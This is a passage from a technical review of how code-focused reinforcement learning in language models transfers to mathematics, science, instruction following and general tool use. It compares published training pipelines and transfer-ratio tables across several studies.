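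Only induction resembles ordinary code RL. In deduction and abduction, the model traces a program without running it and writes down a value, much as in Reasoning Gym's algorithmic puzzles or the CodeI/O tasks in *ROSS*.

### Gains in mathematics and the comparison with ordinary code RL

The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. AceCoder and CodeR1 are models of about 7 billion parameters that other teams trained by reinforcement learning on collections of programming problems.

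| Training | Starting model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 | 38.4 | +10.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 18.8 | 26.5 | +7.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 23.9 | 39.1 | +15.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 20.2 | 43.0 | +22.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 6.8 | +3.4 |
| AceCoder, reward model | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 23.9 | 27.5 | +3.6 |
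| AceCoder, rule-based reward | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 23.9 | 28.5 | +4.6 |
| AceCoder, reward model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.0 | 37.4 | +0.4 |
| AceCoder, rule-based reward | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.0 | 36.9 | −0.1 |
| CodeR1, 2,000 problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.0 | 35.6 | −1.4 |
| CodeR1, 12,000 problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.0 | 33.5 | −3.5 |

Zhao and colleagues report that the six ordinary code models gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics (0.6 when recalculated from the rounded scores), compared with 10.9 and 15.2 for their own two 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models. But the models started from different levels. Four of the six code models began as a Qwen instruct model that already scored 37.0, while both Absolute Zero models began far lower and finished at 38.4 and 39.1. Absolute Zero therefore brought its models to about the level that Qwen's own instruction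 training had already reached. The standard error of these averages is probably about two points, because three of the six tests have only 30 or 40 problems and each model had one attempt.

Among the models that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which are the fair ones to compare, Absolute Zero added 15.2 points and AceCoder added 3.6 or 4.6. This difference is the paper's best evidence that training on self-made puzzles transfers to mathematics better than training on ordinary programming problems.

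Transfer also looks strong compared with direct training on mathematics. Another team's model, SimpleRL-Zoo, started from Qwen2.5-7B and scored 38.5 after reinforcement learning on 8,500 mathematics problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 41.6 after training on 57,000. Absolute Zero's transfer ratio is 0.99 against SimpleRL-Zoo and 0.77 against Open-Reasoner-Zero, well above the 0.35 from code in Guru. But the training recipes differed in many ways. Training on something unrelated might also have produced much of the same gain, and nobody tested this with these models.

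Some of the gain probably comes from changes in how the model presents its answers. The 14-billion-parameter coder model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion one. This is odd for a larger model from the same family and suggests that the starting score understates its ability. Its gain was 7.6 points larger, but its final score was only 3.9 points higher. Test conditions also affect the size of the gains. In the retest by Hu and colleagues, the starting model failed nearly every MBPP exercise. Both of Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter starting models, however, scored above 65% on a stricter version of MBPP, and training raised their programming scores by only 3.2 and 5.0 points.

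Training the model to invent puzzles seems to matter less than training it to solve them. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model only to solve puzzles, and prompted it for new ones, it still reached 36.0 in mathematics, a gain of 8.5 points compared with 10.9 when it was trained to do both.

### Why Mistral's model gained so much more

Code-only training added 17.5 points on AIME 2024 for Mistral, but almost nothing on average for the six code models in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. The choice of tests does not explain the difference, because on AIME 2024 alone, the scores of four of the six models did not change and the other two models each solved two more problems.

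Prior tuning explains part of the gap. The instruct models had little left to gain from learning to lay out an answer, and none of the four improved on MATH500. Li and colleagues found a 3-point gain on MATH500 from the same instruct model, but that now looks more like noise. SWE-RL also fits this pattern, since it gained 2.8 points in mathematics with a lenient grader. But prior tuning can't explain the whole gap, because AceCoder's gains from the coder model were also small, and Mistral's checkpoint was already fairly good at AIME.

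Larger model size could also help. Mistral's model had 24 billion parameters, and Absolute Zero's gains grew from 7.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 22.8 points at 14 billion. SWE-RL's 70-billion-parameter model is a counterexample, although it came from the Llama family and was trained with a different kind of reward.

There is little evidence on how the amount of training affects transfer. CodeR1 did worse in mathematics with 12,000 problems than with 2,000, and SWE-RL's 1,600 steps brought only a small gain. The number of problems or steps may matter less than how much reasoning the model practises in each answer. Mistral's prompt encouraged long drafts, and Absolute Zero's answers grew longer during training, especially in abduction, where the model tries one input after another until one works. An instruct model can often write a short program with little written reasoning, and code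 RL gives it no particular incentive to write more.

This explanation makes programming itself less important, but one result from Absolute Zero suggests that it matters. Induction is the only puzzle type in which the model writes a program, so it is the part of the training that resembles ordinary programming. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 33.3 in mathematics instead of 38.4. The result comes from a single training run, but the drop is large.

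## Coding stages inside full training pipelines: Nemotron-Cascade and Rufus-Air

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on code and little else. Developers of general models usually add code training after several other kinds of training, when the model has already made most of the easy gains from better formatting. NVIDIA and Amazon have each published test scores for a model before and after every training stage. These scores show what a coding stage does to a model that is already good at mathematics, science questions and following instructions. However, the comparisons are not controlled, because nobody trained a second copy from the same checkpoint on something else.

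### Nemotron-Cascade

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three models at NVIDIA, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. After supervised training, each model went through five stages of reinforcement learning. The first was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. The next four were instruction following, mathematics, Code RL and software repair, in that order.

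The Code RL stage used about 9,800 contest problems, and a program earned a reward only if it passed every test. The table gives the average score of the three models after each of the last four stages. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from software projects.

| Test | After instruction following | After mathematics | After Code RL | After software repair |
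|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 87.0 | 90.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.6 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| GPQA | 67.1 | 65.7 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.2 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| IFEval | 85.0 | 87.0 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 88.2 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.4 | 69.3 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.0 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Mathematics scores stayed about the same after Code RL. AIME 2024 scores changed by −1.9, −1.1 and 0.0 points in the three models, and AIME 2025 scores by +1.6, −1.4 and +0.2. Each score averages 64 runs of the test, so a loss of five points would have been easy to see. The models already averaged 90.3 on AIME 2024 when Code RL began, so they could not have gained anything like the 17.5 points that Mistral's model did. The problems they still missed were also the hardest ones. During the mathematics stage, the models solved nearly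 all the easy AIME problems but fewer than 30% of the hard ones, until Wang and colleagues allowed longer answers. The AIME scores are therefore good evidence that code training did not harm the models' mathematics, but almost no evidence on whether such training can improve it.

Code RL raised GPQA scores in all three models, by 3.9, 1.7 and 2.7 points. But the average had fallen during the two previous stages, and these gains only returned it to 68.5, its level after RLHF. IFEval scores rose by 2.0 points during mathematics training and fell by 1.8 during Code RL, ending close to their level after the instruction-following stage. On IFBench, which tests less familiar kinds of instruction, the three models changed by +2.0, −2.3 and 0.0 points.

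Wang and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation between checkpoints and between test runs. Small real effects that cancel out over several stages would produce the same pattern, and distinguishing the two explanations would require repeated training runs.

In the software stage, the model received a bug report and the relevant files and wrote its fix in a single answer, so this was not agentic coding RL. The reward was computed without executing the code. A fix identical to the developer's earned 1, one that changed nothing earned 0, and an unreadable one earned −1. For any other fix, the reward was the probability that another language model assigned to "yes" when asked whether the fix was equivalent to the developer's.

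This stage raised SWE-bench Verified by 5.2, 5.6 and 3.5 points. No other score in the table moved by more than a point in any of the models, including LiveCodeBench, which changed by +0.4, −0.4 and −0.2. The earlier code RL had changed SWE-bench Verified by only +0.8, +1.0 and −0.1. Contest problems and bug fixes are both programming, but training on one barely helped with the other, so large gains in more distant skills would be surprising.

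RLHF produced the biggest improvement in contest programming, even though Wang and colleagues had removed all prompts about mathematics and competitive programming from that stage. It raised the average LiveCodeBench v6 score from 58.8 to 68.9, about three times the gain from Code RL. They credit the gain to shorter and less repetitive answers, which are more likely to finish within the length limit. The comparison with Code RL favors RLHF, which came first and had more room for improvement. Still, the result agrees with *Where and What to Reward?*, in which training on chat prompts raised HumanEval scores almost as much as training on mathematics did.

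### Coding RL in Rufus-Air

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe a longer pipeline at Amazon. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. After supervised training, the model went through seven stages of reinforcement learning:

1. Reasoning RL, on mathematics, science questions and puzzles
2. Coding RL, on single-answer programming problems
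3. Instruction following
4. General Agent, on tool use in simulated services
5. Coding Agent, on command-line and software tasks
6. Search Agent, on questions that require web research
7. RLHF

Rufus-Air put RLHF last because the RLHF reward is the easiest for a model to exploit, whereas Nemotron-Cascade put RLHF first because it made later training more efficient.

Coding RL used 29,405 problems, about half of them rewritten versions of existing problems with tests designed to catch faulty programs. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all its tests (50 at most) and 0 otherwise. The LiveCodeBench v6 score rose from 68.6 to 75.9, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose only from 85.1% to 87.4%, so most of the gain came from more reliable answers to problems it could already solve some of the time. The 75.9 may be slightly inflated because Chang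 and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest score on this benchmark.

The table for this stage covers only LiveCodeBench, so measuring the effect on other skills requires comparing scores from the Reasoning RL table (before) and the instruction-following table (after). The AIME 2025 score went from 88.0 to 87.6, a difference of about a tenth of one problem. This is no evidence of a change, because repeated tests of an earlier checkpoint under the same conditions differed by 4.6 points. The model was also missing fewer than four of the 30 problems before this stage, so this test, like NVIDIA's, could have shown a large loss but not a large improvement.

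GPQA is harder to interpret because the reported scores conflict. The score falls from 73.5 before Coding RL to 67.9 after it, a loss of 5.6 points, which is slightly more than the 5.3 points that Reasoning RL had just added. The table that gives 67.9 also gives 71.1 for the next checkpoint, after instruction-following training, but a third table gives that checkpoint 73.36. If the scores in the table with 67.9 are all about 2.3 points too low, the loss from Coding RL is only about 3.3 points. Chang and colleagues mention both the low score and the conflicting values but do not explain them.

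A real loss is possible, but the published figures don't establish one. The model's answers grew longer during Coding RL, and Chang and colleagues had to raise the length limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens partway through because 11–28% of answers were being cut off. If the model also began to write longer answers to science questions, more of them might have run past the limit on the GPQA test. The instruction-following stage then shortened its answers, and the GPQA score rose. This is consistent with the truncation explanation, but without truncation figures for GPQA it is only a guess. Retesting both checkpoints with the same settings would answer the question with little compute. The finished model scored 75.6, so any loss was temporary.

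### Two agent stages compared

The Coding Agent stage applied RL to about 4,000 agentic coding tasks. The model ran shell commands, sometimes for more than a hundred steps, and earned a reward only if the final state passed every test. The General Agent stage, immediately before it, is a useful comparison because its tasks, about 2,000 in total, were set in simulated online services and included no software repairs. For example, the model had to create a playlist of an artist's most popular songs, and a program then checked the service's database.

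The Coding Agent stage started from the model that the General Agent stage had produced, so the table shows what each stage added in turn.

| Test | Change after General Agent | Change after Coding Agent |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | +2.15 | +2.28 |
| AIME 2026 | +0.52 | −0.20 |
| IFEval | +1.43 | −0.48 |
| GPQA | +3.03 | not reported |
| SWE-bench Verified | not reported | +2.20 |

The Coding Agent stage neither improved nor visibly harmed mathematics or instruction following, where scores were already high (87.6 on AIME 2026 and 96.2 on IFEval). Its only gain outside agent work was in contest programming, measured by LiveCodeBench. The General Agent stage had produced nearly the same gain without any software tasks, so the cause was probably not specific to software work.

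Both gains may also partly be recovery from an earlier drop. The model scored 75.9 on LiveCodeBench after Coding RL but 71.2 when the General Agent stage began. Instruction-following training, which came in between and limited answers to 16,000 tokens, may have caused the drop. The two agent stages then raised the score to 75.6. However, the 75.9 comes from a separate evaluation, so the drop may only reflect a change in test conditions.

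The Coding Agent stage is a weak test of what agentic coding RL can do. Chang and colleagues stopped it when their computing budget ran out, and even its effect on software repair was small. The stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.2 points, or 11 of the 500 bug reports, but the finished model scored 65.6, the same as before the stage. Either of the two later stages could have undone the gain, since nobody ran that benchmark between them. The stage's published results also include no test of general tool use, where agentic coding seems most likely to help.

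### How one stage can undo another

Every stage changes the same parameters, and its reward usually doesn't measure skills learned in earlier stages, so the model can lose those skills without penalty. Wang and colleagues expect this to be rare, partly because the model learns from its own answers, an explanation that *RL's Razor* also supports. They add that most rewards favour similar things, such as correct and concise answers. They expect trouble mainly when two stages use similar prompts but reward conflicting behaviour.

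In the three Nemotron-Cascade models, RLHF lowered IFEval scores by 20.8, 20.7 and 13.6 points. IFEval checks exact compliance with rules such as word limits, while the RLHF reward model favoured answers that people would like, and the two kinds of prompt overlapped. The next stage rewarded exact compliance and raised IFEval by 25 to 40 points, but it lowered Arena-Hard, which measures general answer quality, by 2 to 4 points. Code RL had a much smaller effect on every skill. Mathematics and programming both reward a correct final result, so the two stages conflict little.

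Developers can reduce such conflicts by changing the reward or the prompts. For the two models that always reason at length, Wang and colleagues gave no credit to answers that broke an instruction and ranked the remaining answers by the reward model's score. In *Rufus-Air*, a trial of RLHF on unfiltered chat prompts noticeably damaged coding and instruction following, so Chang and colleagues filtered the prompts before the final run. Such checks improve the model, but tables from finished pipelines probably understate how often coding runs badly damage other skills, because developers are unlikely to build a release on a run that caused such damage.

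NVIDIA's own reports disagree about how serious the problem is. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), published in the same month as *Nemotron-Cascade*, described training on many kinds of task at once as more stable than training in stages, which it said often degrades some abilities. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable gains from training on 21 environments (sets of tasks, each with its own tools and scoring) together, and "severe regressions on other benchmarks" from training on only one. This claim covers single-environment training in general, not code in particular. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained a later model in the series on one dataset at a time, but they tested the software-trained version only on coding, so their results don't show whether software training affected other skills.

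### Code alone, from a shared starting point

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tests the claim directly on a small model. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Base supervised training on 14 million examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from that checkpoint for 400 steps each, one each for code, mathematics, science, instruction following and office-style tool use. This design provides a common starting point and training runs on unrelated subjects, both of which the pipelines lack.

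| Test | Starting model | Code | Mathematics | Science | Instruction following | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 77.7 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 57.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 70.4 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| GPQA | 42.7 | 46.6 | 58.5 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 46.1 |
| IFEval | 79.5 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 78.9 | 90.9 | 81.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 57.7 | 60.8 | 63.0 |
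| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 54.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 54.3 |

No specialist regressed severely. The code specialist's only loss was 0.7 points on IFEval, and no specialist lost more than that on any of the study's nine tests. The regressions in *Nemotron 3 Super* may have come from longer training, or from environments whose rewards conflict more, such as chat and safety.

The code specialist gained an average of 4.7 points on the two AIME tests, compared with 20.4 for the mathematics specialist, a transfer ratio of 0.23. On GPQA, the ratio was 0.35 relative to direct training on science. These scores match the paper's description of mathematics, code and science as improving one another. But instruction-following training added 10.5 points on AIME, more than twice as much as code training did, so here too, much of the mathematics gain after code training may have had nothing to do with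 programming.

Transfer also occurred in the reverse direction, as training on office-style tool use improved contest programming. It raised LiveCodeBench v5 by 7.0 points and v6 by 2.3, compared with 9.1 and 6.9 from code training. The gains on the two editions differ so much that the size of the effect is very uncertain, but its direction matches the General Agent stage in *Rufus-Air*. Code training, however, added only 0.6 points on a tool-calling test where direct training added 9.1.

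### Mixing, merging and distilling

A developer who wants all five skills in one model can mix the training data from the start. *To Mix or To Merge* compares this approach with combining the five specialists afterwards. The simplest way to combine them is to merge their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{5} (\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the parameters of the shared starting model, $\theta_k$ denotes those of specialist $k$, and $\lambda$ scales each specialist's changes from $\theta_0$. A plain average of the specialists sets $\lambda$ to 1/5, so it applies only a fifth of each specialist's changes. That probably explains why it scored 53.7 over the nine tests, compared with 48.0 for the starting model and about 61 for better methods. One of those methods, Ties-merging, discards small changes and resolves conflicts where specialists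 change the same parameter in opposite directions.

On-policy distillation, with each specialist as the teacher for its own subject, scored 61.6, about the same as mixed training at 61.2. But mixed training needed only 58.3% as many GPU hours as training five specialists and then distilling them. The code specialist took the most GPU hours to train, about 6,400 of the roughly 17,200.

Combining skills raised mathematics scores and slightly lowered code scores. The mixed model scored 81.2 on AIME 2024, above the mathematics specialist's 77.7, but 63.2 on LiveCodeBench v5, below the code specialist's 65.0. Merging only the mathematics and code specialists had a similar effect, raising the AIME 2024 score by 2.6 points and lowering the LiveCodeBench v5 score by 4.6. The researchers also report that mixed training severely weakened the model's checking of its intermediate steps.

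NVIDIA has since combined these approaches. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, still train in stages, but they train on several subjects together when the answers have similar formats and the subjects interfere little with each other. They also save the best checkpoint for each subject and distil from it to recover skills that other stages have damaged. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts software engineering, command-line work, office tasks, mathematics, search and general tool use into a single stage of training with verifiable rewards. This protects the model's other skills while it learns to code, but there is no checkpoint from just before or after the coding, so outsiders cannot tell what the coding contributed.

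## From coding agents to general tool use: DeepSeek-V3.2

Amazon's results for Rufus-Air left open whether training on agentic coding helps with other tasks that use tools. DeepSeek addressed this question for an open model it released in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on coding and search tasks did not improve general tool use, but training on synthetic everyday tasks did.

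### The DeepSeek comparison

DeepSeek used three tests of tool use. In τ²-bench, the model handles simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe test how well the model uses outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools.

The comparison involved three models:

- DeepSeek-V3.2-SFT, which had only had supervised training.
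- The same model after reinforcement learning on synthetic general tasks alone.
- DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental version from September 2025, whose agent training covered only search and code.

Training on the synthetic tasks brought "substantial" improvements over the supervised model on all three tests. DeepSeek reports that restricting reinforcement learning to code and search "does not improve performance on these benchmarks". It plots this comparison in a chart but doesn't give the scores in the text or tables. Taken literally, the claim means the transfer ratio from code and search to general tool use is about zero.

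The positive half of the result is more reliable because it compares a single model before and after training. The negative half depends on V3.2-Exp, which differed from the other two models in several ways. DeepSeek merged reasoning, agent and alignment training into one stage for that model, so its reinforcement learning was not limited to code and search. The reasoning or alignment training could have hidden a gain from code. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of code from that of search.

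V3.2-SFT may also have been a hard model to beat. DeepSeek's supervised data came from specialist models in six fields, including general agent work. If V3.2-SFT had already learned tool use by imitating that specialist, V3.2-Exp could have gained something from code and still scored no higher than V3.2-SFT.

DeepSeek also ran the synthetic training in non-thinking mode, where the model acts without first reasoning at length. This kept long reasoning from affecting the comparison, but it might also have hidden a benefit of coding practice, because an agent that learned to plan better from coding might show it mainly in thinking mode. In the finished model, thinking added 7.3 points on MCP-Universe and 11.5 on MCP-Mark, compared with 1.0 on SWE-bench Verified.

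*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) supports the value of synthetic tasks in much smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Training in simulated environments produced large gains on τ²-bench and on a test of multi-turn function calling. Reinforcement learning on ToolStar, an existing dataset that includes mathematics and search problems, did not significantly improve agent work. This contrast is similar to DeepSeek's, and neither isolates the effect of software tasks.

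### A synthetic task and its checker

One of DeepSeek's synthetic tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou. The plan can't repeat any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and every hotel, restaurant and attraction must be in the city where the traveler is staying that day. The rules for the second day depend on the price of the hotel, and are looser for cheaper hotels. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the afternoon ticket must cost less than 120 yuan.

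The model has 14 functions for looking things up, such as listing the hotels in a city or finding transport between two cities, and one for submitting the plan. It has to search many combinations, since a change of hotel can make a restaurant unacceptable. Checking a finished plan is much easier, because a program only has to look up each choice in the database and compare it with the rules.

An AI agent built these tasks. Given a category such as trip planning, it collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote functions to access it. It then wrote a simple task and two Python programs, one to solve the task and one to check the answer. The solving program could use only these functions and ordinary logic, so every task had a solution that a model could reach with its tools. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised one of the programs. Once the solution passed,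 the agent made the task harder and repeated the process.

DeepSeek then tried reinforcement learning on the tasks and kept those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, about 5% of the agent tasks used for V3.2. The rest included 24,667 coding tasks and 50,275 search tasks. If a small set of synthetic tasks can improve tool use when a much larger set of coding and search tasks does not, the kind of task probably matters more than the number of tasks.

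The tasks were also hard for models trained extensively on code. On a random sample of 50 tasks, V3.2-Exp solved 12% in a single attempt, and GPT-5, the best model from another developer, solved 62%.

### How the work differs from repairing a repository

*MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of task in the same framework. The software agent receives a bug report and a single tool, a command shell, with which it can search the project, edit files and run tests. Hidden tests then check whether the repair worked. In the general tasks, the agent might place an order, move money between accounts or update a customer record. It has to use the functions that each application provides, and a program then checks the application's database for the correct change.

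Coding and customer-service tasks are scored similarly, by checking the final state, but a coding agent can find most of what it needs in the repository's files, while a customer-service agent has to get some of its information from the customer. If a traveler asks to change a flight, the agent may have to ask which booking they mean, check whether the fare allows changes, and refuse if it does not. Ordinary repository tasks give no practice at asking a person for missing details or turning down a request because of company policy.

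Mistakes are also often harder to undo outside software. A software agent can usually edit a file, run the tests and undo the edit if they fail. An agent that has transferred money to the wrong account may not be able to reverse it, and there is often no test suite to run beforehand. It needs to check the details before acting, whereas a software agent can often make progress by trying something and reading the error message.

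Coding and general tool use overlap in these tests, because MCP-Mark includes tasks on GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. DeepSeek's synthetic tasks share the main features of general tool-use tests, with named functions, a database and a list of conditions to satisfy. DeepSeek notes that its model was not exposed to the tests' own environments or tools during training. But planning a trip with lookup functions is much closer to rebooking a flight than fixing a Python library is, so training on the synthetic tasks required less transfer.

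### Coding agents tested on other work

*SkyRL-Agent* (2025) tests agentic coding RL more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on software repair alone and compared it with the original model on one software test and three others: Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line jobs; BrowseComp-Plus, which requires repeated searches of a fixed document collection; and WebArena, which involves tasks on working websites such as shops and forums.

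| Test | Original Qwen3-32B | After software training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 24.4 | 39.4 | +15.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 13.75 | 16.25 | +2.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 18.1 | 19.4 | +1.3 |
| WebArena | 15.8 | 17.0 | +1.2 |

All the scores rose, but the gains outside software repair are small. The gain on Terminal-Bench is two tasks out of 80. BrowseComp-Plus and WebArena each have more than 800 tasks, but each score still has a standard error of about 1.3 points, as large as the gains. The results are compatible with no transfer or with a few points of it.

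The agent apparently learned to keep looking for longer, and this habit did seem to carry over. During software training, its average number of turns grew from 18 to 25 and it searched more often. On BrowseComp-Plus, the trained model also took more turns than the original (4.6 compared with 3.68), but this produced few additional correct answers.

The main contrary evidence comes from Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi trained a model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active at a time, on about 120,000 coding environments. It reports that this large-scale training generalized well to other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The evidence is again a chart without scores in the text, and the report describes no comparison run trained on an unrelated subject.

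Xiaomi and DeepSeek could both be right. Xiaomi used almost five times as many coding environments as DeepSeek lists for V3.2, and some transfer might appear only at that scale. Xiaomi's coding tasks were also more varied, including bug reports, web development and command-line problems from question-and-answer sites.

τ²-bench left little room for transfer, however. Before the final stage of training, Xiaomi's general model scored 75.9 and the best of its specialist models scored 79.6, so even perfect transfer from code would probably have added only about four points. Xiaomi also trained specialists in search and general tool use, which it would have had less reason to do if training on code were enough.

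The tool-calling scores in *To Mix or To Merge* suggest very little transfer from single-answer code RL, with a ratio of 0.07. Agentic coding should transfer better because it involves tools, but no published experiment reports both scores needed to calculate a reliable ratio.

### How much to read and how far to plan

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, asked which features of a training environment protect a model's performance elsewhere. Their four environments, none of which involved training on code, were WebShop (a simulated online store), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target), ALFWorld (household chores described in text) and SciWorld (similar actions in a science laboratory).

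The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. Each run lasted 150 steps, and they repeated each with three seeds. Because the original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, they first gave it supervised training in SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the results from that starting point. The last column averages the changes in the three environments where the model did not train.

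| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average steps | Gain in the same environment | Average change in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Every run lowered scores in all three other environments, so these results only show how to limit the loss of other skills. The two training environments that caused the smallest drops gave the model a lot to read and required long plans. Of the other two, WebShop has long product pages but shorter tasks, and ALFWorld has longer tasks but little to read.

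Surface similarity between tasks was a poor guide to transfer. Training on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, cut the score on SciWorld, which simulates laboratory work, from 18.0% to 10.0%, even though the two involve similar actions. Training on Sokoban, a grid puzzle unrelated to laboratory work, cut the score only to 13.0%.

Four environments are too few to establish a rule, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". Their measure of planning also reflects difficulty as well as length, because they counted every failed attempt as 50 steps. Three of the four averages fall between 42 and 44, mostly because the model failed often.

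Another explanation is that a model forgets more when it learns more. ALFWorld training produced the largest gain and the most damage, and SciWorld training produced the least of each. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training longer on Sokoban, until its gain reached 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's 60.6. The Sokoban model still ranked above the ALFWorld and WebShop models in the other environments, so the amount learned cannot be the whole explanation.

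They also directly increased the amount of reading by adding irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall, to what the model saw in half of the training attempts. The task itself stayed the same. The WebShop model's average success on other tasks was 17.7% with the added text and 13.3% without it, compared with 18.0% before training. The Sokoban and ALFWorld models improved by only a little over one point. From a different starting checkpoint, the added text improved most scores but lowered both Sokoban scores. This is decent evidence that practice at ignoring irrelevant text can protect other skills, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment on planning.

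Coding would probably do well on both measures. Repository agents have to find a few relevant lines in a large project, and their tasks are long. In Luo and colleagues' training runs, the average response grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens on software tasks and from 1,000 to just over 5,000 on everyday applications. If the pattern holds for code, agentic coding RL should do relatively little harm to other agent skills. That would fit the small positive changes in *SkyRL-Agent*. It would also be compatible with DeepSeek's result, since an environment can preserve a skill without improving it.

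Earlier training also affects how much a model loses on other tasks. After training on Sokoban, the model's WebShop score fell by 56% without earlier supervised practice, but by only 11% with it. The effect was reversed for Sokoban, which was not part of that practice. Training on WebShop left the Sokoban score almost unchanged in the model without supervised practice, but lowered it from 14.1% to 9.0% in the model with it. Large developers often include general tool use in their supervised data, so reinforcement learning on code may damage that skill less in their models than these experiments with a small model suggest.

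### Familiar and unfamiliar interfaces

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, also without training on code, using Qwen2.5 instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It uses WebShop and ALFWorld again and adds SearchQA, where the model answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, a crafting game; and BabyAI, a grid world where the model follows instructions.

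Learning carried over well within an environment. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. But much less carried over to new environments: the larger model gained an average of 41.5 points where it trained and 3.4 elsewhere, while the smaller one gained 50.7 and 3.3.

Xi and colleagues tested every model in every environment, so their scores give 20 transfer ratios for the larger model. The rows in this table are training environments and the columns are test environments.

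| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | – | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| SearchQA | 0.32 | – | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.61 |
| TextCraft | 0.17 | 0.07 | – | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ALFWorld | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.05 | – | 0.27 |
| BabyAI | −0.32 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 | – |

The median is about 0.09, far below the 0.58 from code to mathematics in *Magistral*. Training in any of the other environments helped on both TextCraft and BabyAI, but the gains were large relative to direct training only on BabyAI. The model already scored 67% on BabyAI, and direct training added just 21.8 points, so modest gains produce high ratios.

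The most useful transfer between different tasks was from SearchQA to WebShop. The original model tended to paste a shopper's entire request into the search box. After training on SearchQA's questions, it searched for the important details and picked out relevant information from the results. Both environments reward the same way of searching, though their goals differ.

Xi and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the interface. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and they argue that the model came to depend on this list. On WebShop, which has no such list, its score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. They think ALFWorld is hard to transfer to because it answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which doesn't tell the model what went wrong.

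The same BabyAI training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%. If dependence on a list of actions caused the larger model's drop, it should have hurt the smaller model too. The interface may still matter, but its effect evidently depends on the model.

Coding agents also handle some changes of interface. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code with only a command shell, then tested it under two harnesses with different tools and prompts. It completed 5 of 20 very long software projects under one harness, up from 1 before training. Under the other, it scored 14.6 points above a published result for the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. An unfamiliar harness is therefore not a great obstacle when the work is familiar. Customer service tasks change both the harness and the work, so a poor result there would not show which change caused it.

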